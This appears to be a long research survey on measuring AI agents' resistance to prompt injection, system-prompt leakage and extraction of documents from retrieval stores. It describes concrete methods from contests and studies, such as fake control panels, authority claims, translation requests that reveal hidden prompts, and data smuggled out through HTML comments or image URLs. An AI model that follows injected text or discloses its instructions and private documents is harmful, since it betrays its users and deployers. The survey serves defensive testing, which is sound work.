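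As with AgentDojo, developers often know which attacks will be used to test a defence while they are building it, and they sometimes train on those attacks. Image recognition researchers had the same problem years earlier, when models trained to resist a fixed set of manipulated images kept failing on new ones. According to Nasr and colleagues, the training that helped was the kind that generated new attacks against the model as it learned, and it protected only against the types of attack used.

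A low score may also reflect how the test works. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, whereas AgentDojo expects an agent to act at once. The attack then fails, whatever the agent would have done if a busy user had answered "yes". (Asking may still be a useful defence, if the question makes clear what the agent is about to do.)

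Nasr and colleagues conclude that an experiment can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A low rate of successful attacks could simply mean that the attacks were weak, so a report of one needs to describe how hard the testers tried to break the defence.

### PISmith, an attacker that trains in advance

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write injections. Strong defences make this difficult because, when almost every attempt fails, the attack model starts to repeat the few texts that worked and stops trying new ones. PISmith therefore rewards variety while successes are rare, and makes the model learn more from each success. Together, these two changes raised its success rate on single attempts against the smaller version of Meta SecAlign from 5% to 87%.

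The attack model trained on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset, but it also worked on twelve other datasets, including RAG questions and long documents. With ten attempts per case, it succeeded in nearly all cases. The best fixed attack had an average success rate of 7%.

An LLM judge scored these thirteen tests, and because each case allowed ten attempts, some reported successes may be false. The same judge gave the simplest attack a success rate of only 4%, so it can't have been marking many failures as successes, though attacks optimised against a judge's verdict may mislead it more often. On AgentDojo, where programs check the results, PISmith succeeded within ten attempts in 78% of cases against GPT-4o-mini and 38% against GPT-5-nano. After training on some AgentDyn tasks as well, it reached 75% against GPT-5-nano, so the earlier 38% partly reflected the attacker's limited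 training.

Yin and colleagues also tested seven defences added to another model. None of them resisted PISmith while preserving the model's usefulness. The defences that blocked more attacks did so largely by blocking harmless text too.

### AutoPI and the case for different kinds of attack

PISmith and most similar programs maximise their success rate. Damianakis and Psounis argue that this leaves gaps, because an attacker rewarded only for success keeps using a few reliable methods. The developer who repairs the product then learns about only those methods.

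Their program, AutoPI, works through a catalogue of 132 specific techniques, grouped into the 34 broader ones described earlier. It writes an injection for each specific technique, then revises the injections that fail. They compared AutoPI with a version that only rewrites AgentDojo's standard injection, and with Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, with no added defence.

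| Attacker | Cases broken | Techniques that worked at least once |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full catalogue, up to 529 attempts | 43% | 31 of 34 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the standard injection, up to 601 attempts | 68% | 20 of 34 |
| Climbing the Hill, with equal computing | 84% | 21 of 34 |

The technique count for Climbing the Hill comes from a longer run of up to 100 attempts per case. Almost all of its successful injections claimed some kind of authority. A firm that used only Climbing the Hill would learn that its assistant was easy to break, but might miss that an instruction in another language also worked.

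Damianakis and Psounis cite evidence that such gaps matter. In one study, training a model on attacks that mostly followed two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar type of attack from 26% to 31%. Google DeepMind found that a general adaptive attacker broke 40% of scenarios on Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 attempts, while one restricted to imitating the turns of a conversation broke 64%. The general attacker could use that technique too, but evidently didn't use it enough.

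The size of AutoPI's lead is less certain. The catalogue used to count techniques also guides AutoPI's attacks, and an attacker with more successes has more chances to add a new technique to its count. In samples of 98 successes each, AutoPI covered about 23 techniques and the best rival, a program called PIMiner, covered about 20. Coverage also doesn't measure how much harm each technique could do.

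Claude Haiku 5.5 was a much harder target. AutoPI broke 6 of 97 cases with up to 529 attempts per case, the standard injection broke 4, and Climbing the Hill and PIMiner broke 5 each. These differences are too small to rank the attacks, but all four did badly even though the model had no added defence. AutoPI used a mid-sized open model to write its attacks, so a stronger model or skilled people might do better.

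### How many attempts a real attacker gets

Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, regardless of how much computing it takes to break. Good encryption can also be broken in principle, but only with more computing power than anyone has. The researchers do not think a defence deserves similar trust if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it in a day.

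A firm might reasonably object that its attackers face tighter limits than the testers did. An outsider who emails an AI office assistant does not see its reasoning or the filter's confidence score, and every failed email may alert someone. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, model an attacker who can plant one text but cannot intervene once the agent starts work.

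On this view, a defence can be worth having even if a determined attacker will eventually beat it. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters usefully stop unsophisticated attacks. Their figures give some idea of how much more work the defences make for an attacker. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median number of queries from 13 to 46, and Spotlighting raised it to 14. Switching to GPT-5 Mini with no defence raised it to 58, more than any of the seven defences did.

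Results from the human contest were more mixed. In one challenge on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. With GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, the share rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%. Attacks also succeeded more often against several other defences than against the undefended agent, probably because different people, with different amounts of practice, attempted each challenge.

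The weakness in the objection is that an attacker can practise elsewhere, where monitoring for failed attempts would not reveal the work. Anyone can download an open model such as Meta SecAlign, train against it in private and send the victim only the finished injection. PISmith's 87% is a success rate per attempt after such training. An attacker can also buy an account for a commercial product and study the product at length, as Aim's researchers did with Copilot.

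Limits on attempts therefore protect a firm's private assistant better than a product on general sale, unless the assistant is a thin wrapper around public components. Keeping the design secret helps less than one might hope, since even attackers who didn't know how MELON worked beat it in most cases. Buyers would benefit most from seeing attack success rates after one, ten and several hundred attempts, along with what the attacker could see and whether practice was allowed.

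### Defences that restrict the system

All twelve defences try to make the model ignore hostile text or catch it with a detector. Another approach limits what the agent can do even if the text fools the model. One such design, CaMeL, turns the user's request into a fixed program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how one model writes the program, while a second, quarantined model reads the untrusted data but cannot change the program. Before each tool call, other software checks the data's origin against security policies.

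Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because the team's attacks would be certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. An injection cannot add a tool call to a plan that the agent made before reading the injected text. This argument is strong, but it rests on the design, not on an attempt to break it, and five members of the team had also helped create CaMeL. The team suggests testing such systems on tasks where the plan has to depend on outside data.

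Such designs also struggle with those tasks, and CaMeL failed every AgentDyn task. Yin and colleagues add that policies are hard to write for varied work, and that policy-based designs mostly suit agents with well-defined tools and offer little for question answering or summaries. A fixed plan also does not stop an agent from paying an attacker's account listed on a forged invoice, unless a policy blocks the payment.

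Less rigid designs have survived some testing, as Progent did against AutoDojo's rewritten attacks. Damianakis and Psounis replayed injections that had worked on the undefended Qwen model against Progent and two other system-level defences. Of 351 cases, 7.7% worked again against Progent, 8.3% against ROPE and 2.6% against DRIFT. They tried each injection once, without revising it, so an attacker who adapted to these defences would probably do better. The defences also lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points.

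Restricting the system has therefore held up better than the twelve defences, at least where an agent can plan its work in advance. An assistant that researches companies on the open web would be much harder to restrict, because each page may change what the assistant needs to do next.

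## Public attack competitions and the attack rates developers publish

Nasr and colleagues' contest is one of several in which members of the public attack AI agents for prize money. Organisers keep the successful attacks and replay them against newer models. These replays produce some of the success rates for injection attacks in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models.

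Detailed results are available for three contests. Microsoft ran one with academic partners, described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025). Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the other two with the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers its Agent Red Teaming contest, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers its Indirect Prompt Injection Arena.

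| | LLMail-Inject | Agent Red Teaming | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | December 2024 to April 2025, in two phases | March to April 2025 | Late 2025 |
| Entrants | 839 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 461,640 | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | About 3,000 in the first phase | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Targets | Two models with added defences | 22 models | 13 models |
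| Rule for success | The assistant sends the right message to the right address, and no defence detects the attack | An automated judge decides, with human review of some appeals | In most scenarios, a program checks the action and an LLM judge checks that the reply hides it |

### An email past named defences

Entrants in LLMail-Inject played an outsider who emails a user of an AI assistant. They had to make the assistant send a message to a specified address. At three of the four levels the message was the word "confirmation", and at the fourth it was a profit forecast from another email. The assistant always read the attacker's email at two levels, but at the other two a retriever had to select it first, as in EchoLeak.

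Entrants knew which defence they faced and how it worked. They could not see the assistant's replies, but the organisers told them which steps of each attack had succeeded, and failed attempts carried no penalty. The defences were Spotlighting, a commercial Microsoft classifier, an LLM judge, and TaskTracker, which checks a model's internal state for signs that an email has changed its task. Entrants could also attack all four at once.

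In the first phase, about 3,000 of 371,000 emails succeeded, or 0.8%. The detectors caught another 21,400 that had made the assistant send the message the attacker wanted, or about seven in eight of the attacks that worked on the model. Emails that the detectors caught triggered the email tool 19% of the time, compared with 4% for those they missed. Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off, in which wording that hides an attack from a detector also makes the model less likely to follow it. Weak entries that neither the detectors nor the model treated as instructions may explain part of the difference.

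The 0.8% makes the defences look stronger than they were against people who kept trying. At the profit forecast level, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the model, many teams eventually succeeded:

| Defence | Share of teams that succeeded, of those that tried |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's classifier | 60% |
| Spotlighting | 53% |
| TaskTracker | 44% |
| LLM judge | 32% |
| All combined | 17% |

Across all levels, teams that beat the classifier made an average of 89 attempts before their first success, and those that beat the LLM judge made an average of 506. GPT-4o-mini was hardest to attack when the assistant read only two emails, which suggests that office assistants that read many documents at once may be easier to attack.

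In the second phase the organisers strengthened the defences, and nobody beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini. They changed the classifier, the judge's prompt, the system prompt and several other things at once, so the result does not show which change helped. Stacking defences also increases false alarms, although the organisers had set each classifier to flag fewer than 5% of harmless test messages.

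### Many models in realistic scenarios

The Agent Red Teaming contest offered $171,800 in prizes for making agents break their rules in 44 simulated scenarios. In one, entrants had to get a shopping assistant to buy a gun, even though its instructions gave the user's age as 14. In a second, they had to obtain another patient's medical records.

Indirect injections succeeded 27% of the time and direct attacks 6%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 37% and 4%. A chat-only scan of the investment firm's assistant would therefore test only direct attacks, which worked less often. These rates count successes per user session. The rate per attempt was only 3.4% (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts), presumably because entrants often made several attempts in one session.

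Entrants broke every model in every scenario, though Anthropic's Claude models resisted attacks most often. More capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.5, for example, was much larger than GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack. Zou and colleagues warn that the attack rate for OpenAI's o3 may be too high because it was added late, after entrants had practiced.

The scoring may also have inflated the rates slightly, because entrants could appeal when the automated judge rejected a successful attack but had no reason to when it accepted a failed one.

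### Attacks that the user would not notice

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena allowed only indirect attacks and usually required the agent's reply to conceal what had happened. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Instructions in a marketing email make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

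Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entrants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that called tools (4.8%) than against coding agents (2.5%). Entrants requested a verdict on 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts, and the rest counted as failures, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

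People choose whether to enter such contests and where to spend their effort, which could distort a comparison between models. Gray Swan reduced this distortion by hiding the models' names, and most models faced a similar number of people, about 130 to 160. But the attacks were less varied than the number of entrants suggests. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues found five such groups of near-identical attacks, and four people wrote all the attacks in four of those groups.

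Entrants could read the whole conversation before writing an injection, and they knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. Few real attackers know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to attacks without follow-up messages. But a stronger attacker can exceed that bound. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to write injections and then tested on a copy of the contest. The model broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans. GPT-5.1 joined the contest partway through, so human entrants had less time to attack it, which may explain part of the gap.

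### How winning entries become test sets

Gray Swan built a private test set of 4,700 attacks from successful entries in the Agent Red Teaming contest. It used a stricter LLM judge to remove doubtful entries, then took up to five for each combination of scenario and model. When it replayed the attacks on 19 models, the models failed in 20 to 60% of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most failed in nearly all scenarios with ten.

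Keeping the attacks private makes it harder for developers to train on the test. The 2,679 attacks that Gray Swan kept from the later contest are less well hidden from the companies it tests, because each participating developer receives the attacks on its own models and on open models to help it improve its defences. A developer that trained on these attacks would have seen part of the test in advance. The British and American institutes receive all the attacks, while the public gets only 95 attacks on Alibaba's Qwen model that failed on every closed model.

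A replay is useful only if attacks transfer, meaning text written for one model also works on another. The 44 stored attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen worked on Opus 4.5. Zou and colleagues had also found that attacks on resistant models transferred best, and that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. The difficulty of a test set therefore depends heavily on which models its attacks came from.

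Replays also favour models released after the contest, because none of the attacks were written for them. Opus 4.5 failed against 2.5% of the 2,679 attacks, or about 67. Entrants had probably written at least 22 of those for Opus 4.5, since the Claude models failed again on at least half of the attacks that had originally broken them.

Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the LLMail-Inject attacks on models that had not been in the contest. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5 with high reasoning. They succeeded 32% of the time on Meta SecAlign, although its developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo.

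In *CounterSteer* (2026), first-phase entries worked on another model 7% of the time. The rate rose to 25% when the researchers removed two warnings about injected instructions from the prompt. Nearly all the entries that worked on the other model imitated the format of a new conversation turn or a tool call. Entries disguised to fool a detector worked about 0.4% of the time, so an attack designed to beat one defence may fail elsewhere.

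Test sets also become less useful as models improve. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that Opus 4.5 failed a Gray Swan benchmark 4.7% of the time when attackers had one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, attacks from the Agent Red Teaming set had a near-zero success rate against the later Claude Mythos Preview, even with 100 attempts. TechFeed reports that Anthropic has since replaced that set with newer contest attacks because its models had almost reached a perfect score.

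### What the system cards report

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with OpenAI's safeguards on, using 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests earlier that year. The attacks covered coding, tool use and computer use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) estimates an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the same month. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Claude Opus 5, or better, on every injection test, so the Opus 5 figures are a rough guide to the newer model. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes an attack success rate on Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15 attempts. The test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, which included coding, tool use and computer use. The quoted passage does not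 mention whether safeguards were on.

A reader might conclude that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra. But both developers also published a result for an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| | Anthropic's test | OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks | 1,130 | 1,810 |
| Attempts per scenario | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| Developer's own model | 2.0% (Opus 5) | 8.5% (Astra) |

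Sol's rate differs by 7 percentage points between the two tests, although both allowed 15 attempts and took their attacks from Gray Swan. The different attack sets probably account for much of this, but the safeguards or the exact version of Sol may also have differed. If Astra's rate fell in the same proportion as Sol's, it would be about 6.3% on Anthropic's test, still well above Opus 5's 2.0%, but a change of test may affect the two models differently. Opus 5 probably resists these stored attacks better, though the margin is uncertain.

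Even one developer's figures can vary greatly with the test. The table combines results from Anthropic's cards for two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, as reported in separate VentureBeat articles.

| Model and setting | Attempts | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% | Not needed |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 1 | 17.8% | – |
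| Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | 7.0% | 2.1% |

Opus 4.6 looks immune in the first row and easy to break in the third. Opus 4.8 also looks worse than the model before it in the coding results, although a stronger attacker or harder tasks may well explain the difference. Opus 4.8 faced Shade, a Gray Swan program that adapts its attacks to the target.

Anthropic's most impressive result is for Opus 5 in a web browser, where no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios tested in Anthropic's own software, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if the scenarios were independent, the true failure rate on similar ones could be about 2.3%. A firm that builds its own browser agent on Opus 5 would also need to reproduce any protections in Anthropic's software to benefit from them.

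OpenAI tested Astra internally with GPT-Red as the attacker. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, and 99.99% of direct ones. But OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models to resist injection, so these results mainly show that the training worked against the kind of attacker it used. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that such rates describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in a real product.

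Developers have an interest in choosing tests on which their models do well, but they also publish some unflattering results. Anthropic warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Anthropic also found, according to Damianakis and Psounis, that training a model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to obey instructions hidden in text that a user pastes. An employee at the investment firm could cause this problem by pasting a stranger's email into the chat box, and a test that planted injections only in tool results would miss it.

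### Independent comparisons and real products

Some of these problems go away when one outside tester runs the same attacks on every model. Gray Swan began publishing such a comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, in late 2026. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the chance of a successful injection across 15 attacks ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Differences this large can help a firm choose a model, but the gap between Argon's 2.3% and the 2.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is too small to be useful.

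Gray Swan says it pays for the public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. It also works with the companies it rates, several of which have sponsored its contests. Nvidia helped develop other tests in the tracker, but its model had the worst injection result, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism in its case.

Most of the contests' agents and data were simulated, and real products have different permissions, filters and users. Attacks developed in a simulation can still work on a real product. OpenAI used GPT-Red to develop an attack on a simulated version of the AI-run vending machine in its office, then used the attack on the real machine. The attack made the machine cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

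Gray Swan ran five more rounds of the Arena between early 2026 and August. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer three-week bug bounty in which the public attacks production agents, including the software around the model, so its results should be more relevant to buyers of those products. The investment firm would still have to test its own assistant, because no contestants have attacked its document index, permissions or email tool.

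## Testing for leaked system prompts and retrieved documents

A leakage test checks what an application discloses, whereas most contest entrants tried to make an agent do something. Leakage tests are hard to score because an outsider doesn't know the true system prompt and can't tell whether the model invented a convincing reply. Whether disclosing a document counts as a leak also depends on the user, since one employee may be allowed to read a document that another must never see.

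### 1,200 applications on six platforms

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, June 2026) reports tests of 1,200 public applications, 200 from each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and agent-building services from Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The researchers collected attack prompts from open-source security communities and sent each one to every application ten times. In total, 1,064 applications (89%) leaked their system prompts. The share ranged from 81% on the best platform to 93.5% on the worst, but the researchers did not reveal which platform had which rate.

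The researchers could not compare the replies with the true prompts, because developers keep those hidden. If a developer had left contact details, the researchers asked whether the text was genuine. Otherwise, they counted it as a leak only if at least 7 of the 10 replies to one attack prompt had consistent content and two reviewers independently judged it to be a leak.

Consistent replies suggest that the model didn't make the text up at random, but they are weaker evidence that the text is genuine. If a travel-planning app is asked for its instructions, the model might invent one about helping users plan trips, and produce much the same text every time. Two reviewers reading the same log could not rule this out. Yang and colleagues contacted 368 developers, so about two-thirds of the 1,064 cases probably rest on consistency and review alone. But some leaks are hard to explain as invented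 text. One travel-planning app disclosed a key for a mapping service, and its developer cancelled the key after the researchers got in touch.

The rule could also miss real leaks. If an attack prompt extracts the system prompt half the time, it has only about a 17% chance of succeeding in at least 7 of 10 independent tries, but an attacker needs only one success. The researchers did send many different attack prompts, which gave each application more chances to fail.

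About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions in their system prompts not to reveal them, so such instructions do not guarantee secrecy. The figure doesn't show whether they help, because the researchers could not read the prompts of the applications that didn't leak and so could not check how many of those had such instructions too.

### Nevan and its planted secret

Testers who write the system prompt themselves know exactly what to look for. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, November 2026) describes a project called Nevan that used this approach to test 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies through one interface. Each model received a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it, even in a translation or a riddle. An attack counted as successful only if the exact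 code appeared in a response.

The attacker was an AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and a researcher directed it part of the time. Software replaced the code with a placeholder in everything the agent read, so the agent could not paste the code into a later message and have a model repeat it back.

The agent extracted the code from 296 models and failed with 50. The other 17 could not be tested, for example because they produced only audio. The success rate was 82% for all the models, or 86% for those that could be tested.

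Most of the successful attacks were simple. Asking a model to translate its instructions into French worked on 116 models, and asking it to rewrite them in simpler English worked on another 67, each with a single message. The agent tried French first and dropped the models that leaked, so it tried later techniques only on the more resistant ones. The counts therefore don't show that French works better than other languages. Working alone, the agent added 59 models in about five and a half hours. Roughly 2,700 later conversations, in which the researcher directed it, added only one more.

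Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 were among the models that did not leak their system prompts. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all leaked theirs, so newer models from these companies seem less likely to leak them. However, GPT-5 did not leak its prompt, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did. Serpa and colleagues did not systematically repeat each technique on each model, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

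Both studies found leaks in more than 80% of cases, but they measured different things. Yang and colleagues attacked finished applications and usually required an attack to work repeatedly. Serpa and colleagues attacked models with no application around them and needed only one success. The code they tried to extract was also meaningless, and a model might be less likely to reveal a credit card number. An output filter that searched for the code might have stopped many of the leaks. Serpa and colleagues acknowledge these limits and warn that a model that did not reveal the code may still do so under a technique they did not try.

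### How studies extract text from a document store

An attacker who wants to extract a document from a RAG application has to get the retriever to fetch it and then get the model to repeat it. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Good and The Bad* with a two-part query. The first part mentions a topic, which determines what the retriever fetches, and the second asks the model to repeat everything in its context.

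The researchers tried the attack on a store of 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron, with GPT-3.5 as the model and two emails retrieved per query. To collect as much as possible, they used random passages from the web as topics. They checked whether each answer shared at least 20 matching tokens in a row with the retrieved emails, and also measured the overlap with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order.

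The leak rate depends heavily on the denominator. Of 250 queries, 121 (48%) produced text closely resembling a retrieved email. The retriever fetched 452 different emails, and the model gave close copies of 208 passages, or 46%. But 208 is only about 0.04% of the emails in the store. The model readily copies what it receives, but 250 random queries can reach very little of the store, which is why the third rate is so low.

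An attacker who wants specific information needs to extract only a small part of a document store. Zeng and colleagues used 250 queries to target particular diseases in a store of 200,000 conversations between doctors and patients, and extracted 148 relevant passages.

In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built their document store from Wikipedia articles newer than the models they tested, so a model was unlikely to be repeating text from its training data. Larger models copied the retrieved text more faithfully. The average ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with the original text, rose from 80 out of 100 for the smallest Llama 2 model to 90 for the largest, probably because larger models are better at following instructions, including an attacker's.

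They also attacked 25 custom GPTs, applications that people build on ChatGPT, and got stored text from all of them within two queries. With 100 queries they extracted 41% of a 77,000-word book and 3% of a collection of 1,569,000 words. The 3% was more text, about 47,000 words compared with about 32,000 from the book. A report on such a test should therefore give the amount of text extracted and the number of queries along with the percentage.

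Later attacks choose their queries more carefully. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) criticises the early method of sending a fixed list of questions because it cannot adapt to explore more of the store. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), some newer attacks use text they have already extracted to choose the next topic. In *ALDEN* (2026), Lyu, He and colleagues estimate which topics the store covers and write queries to match. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) defines the goal as extracting as many different documents as possible.

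In *SNAPRAG* (2026), the attacker's main constraint is the number of queries, so limiting queries per account is a sensible defence, although an attacker with several accounts can get round it. The attacker also doesn't know the size of the document store and so cannot tell what share of it the attack has reached, but testers who own the store can measure that share exactly.

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes other defences that limit how many documents the retriever returns or how loosely they may match the question. The early evidence for returning fewer documents is mixed. Zeng and colleagues found that retrieving four documents per query instead of one barely increased the number of passages leaked, but Qi and colleagues found that models copied more text when they received more. The two teams used different measures,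 and both results could hold if a model copies at greater length from only some of the documents.

These studies treat the whole store as private, so they count every document the attacker gets as a leak. In a company's assistant, most documents are there for staff to read. Showing an analyst the full holiday policy is therefore not a leak, but showing them even one sentence from a confidential board paper is. Testers need accounts with different access rights to distinguish these cases.

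### A leak test with marked documents

The following test combines Nevan's planted secret with such accounts:

1. List what each test account is allowed to see.
2. Generate a random marker string for the system prompt, and separate ones for the title and body of each test document. Any marker that turns up then identifies its source.
3. Add an invented fact to each document, such as a purchase price of £47.3 million for a company that does not exist. This helps to detect a leak in which the model rewords the text and drops the marker.
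4. Upload the documents by the normal route with different permissions, and confirm that an account with the right to read each one can retrieve it.
5. Ask the same questions from every account, each in a new session. Include ordinary questions about the topic, requests for the exact wording, and requests for a translation or summary. Leave the markers and invented facts out of the questions, because the application may simply repeat them.
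6. Search every output for the markers. This includes the visible answer, the list of sources, the page's underlying code, the addresses of links and images, any files created, the tool calls and the retriever's results.
7. Search for the invented facts, and have a person read any answers that look like paraphrases.

Nevan shows why the sixth step covers more than the visible answer. The agent got the code from 18 models by having them write it in an HTML comment, which browsers do not display, and from three by having them save it to a file. EchoLeak sent data out in an image URL. The search should also cover simple disguises, such as a marker encoded in Base64 or written with spaces between its letters.

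A search for markers will miss paraphrases, which *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) counts as leaks even when an attacker collects them over several exchanges. Testers can use a similarity score to compare the meaning of an answer with that of the secret text, but the score can mislead. Yang and colleagues found that when some models refused an attack, their explanations raised the similarity score. To check whether a secret came from a retrieved document, testers can remove the document from the index and ask the question again. If the answer still contains the supposed secret, that text came from another source.

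Suppose the investment firm plants ten documents that all staff may read and ten board papers that only directors may read. Its testers write five questions about each document and ask all of them from an analyst's account and from a director's. They also ask each account's assistant for its system prompt in 20 different ways. The counts below are invented:

| What the testers found | Analyst | Director |
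|---|---|---|
| Staff documents: marker in the answer | 41 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Board papers: returned by the retriever | 10 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Board papers: marker in the answer | 0 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| Board papers: marker only in the list of sources | 3 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Board papers: invented fact, but no marker | 2 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| System prompt: marker in any output | 6 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

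The director is allowed to read everything in the first five rows, but those counts are still useful because they show that the questions about board papers do retrieve the papers. If the director had also retrieved none, the analyst's results would show only that the questions were bad.

The analyst learned something from the board papers in five of the 50 cases, three times from the list of sources and twice from a reworded answer. Testers who searched only the analyst's answers for markers would miss all five. In another five cases the retriever fetched a board paper and the model happened not to use it, which OWASP's testing guide also counts as a failure.

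The testers should then sort the ten retrievals by document. Suppose they all came from two board papers, each of which the retriever returned for all five questions. A leak rate of 20% would then describe the problem poorly. The access rule works for eight of the papers and always fails for the other two, perhaps because someone uploaded them without a permission label. Asking hundreds more questions would reveal little about how many real files have the same fault. Checking the labels of every file in the index would be quicker and more reliable.

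### Whether a leaked system prompt is a vulnerability

The last row of the table is harder to judge, because people disagree about whether a system prompt should be secret. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. On this view, the flaw is whatever makes disclosure dangerous, such as a password in the prompt or a permission rule that only the model enforces. Attackers can also work out many of the instructions by using the application. The 2026 edition of OWASP's list extends the entry to all hidden context, according to SecureFlag, a security training company.

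Many developers see it differently. Some that Yang and colleagues contacted were surprised that users could extract their prompts. Every leaked prompt revealed the application's main tasks and rules, which would help a competitor copy it. Of the six platforms, Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities, while the other four acknowledged the reports without rating them. OpenAI's bug bounty policy excludes such problems because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

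The contents of the leaked prompts give some support to OWASP's view. Among the leaking applications, 1.6% (about 17) disclosed access secrets such as keys, another 2.9% disclosed a developer's personal details, and 4.7% disclosed material from the application's private documents. These are clear security or privacy failures. Most of the other leaks look more like a loss of trade secrets, which may matter a great deal to a small company whose product consists mostly of its prompt.

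A leaked system prompt can help an attacker even if it contains no secrets. Yang and colleagues cite a flaw in Windsurf, a coding assistant, where an attacker could use details from the leaked prompt to misuse a poorly protected tool and steal configuration files. OWASP would presumably say that the tool was the real flaw. The tool does seem to be what needs fixing, although the leak probably made the flaw easier to find.

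Keeping a prompt secret also has a cost. Yang and colleagues tested several defences on 50 realistic system prompts and had a language model score both the leakage and the quality of ordinary answers from 1 to 10. These are the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Answer quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction not to reveal the prompt | 6.14 | 7.64 |
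| SysVec, which replaces the written prompt with learned values inside the model | 1.11 | 4.36 |
| AREA, which keeps the prompt and adds learned values that direct the model's attention to the instruction | 1.40 | 7.13 |

AREA looks like the best compromise, but Yang and colleagues developed it themselves. When they repeatedly rewrote the attacks and kept those whose results came closest to the true prompt, AREA leaked much more of the meaning, mostly as paraphrases. Defences against injection may not help much. Data Sentinel, the detector that uses a secret key, caught only 38% of the attacks on system prompts. Many of these attacks look like harmless requests.

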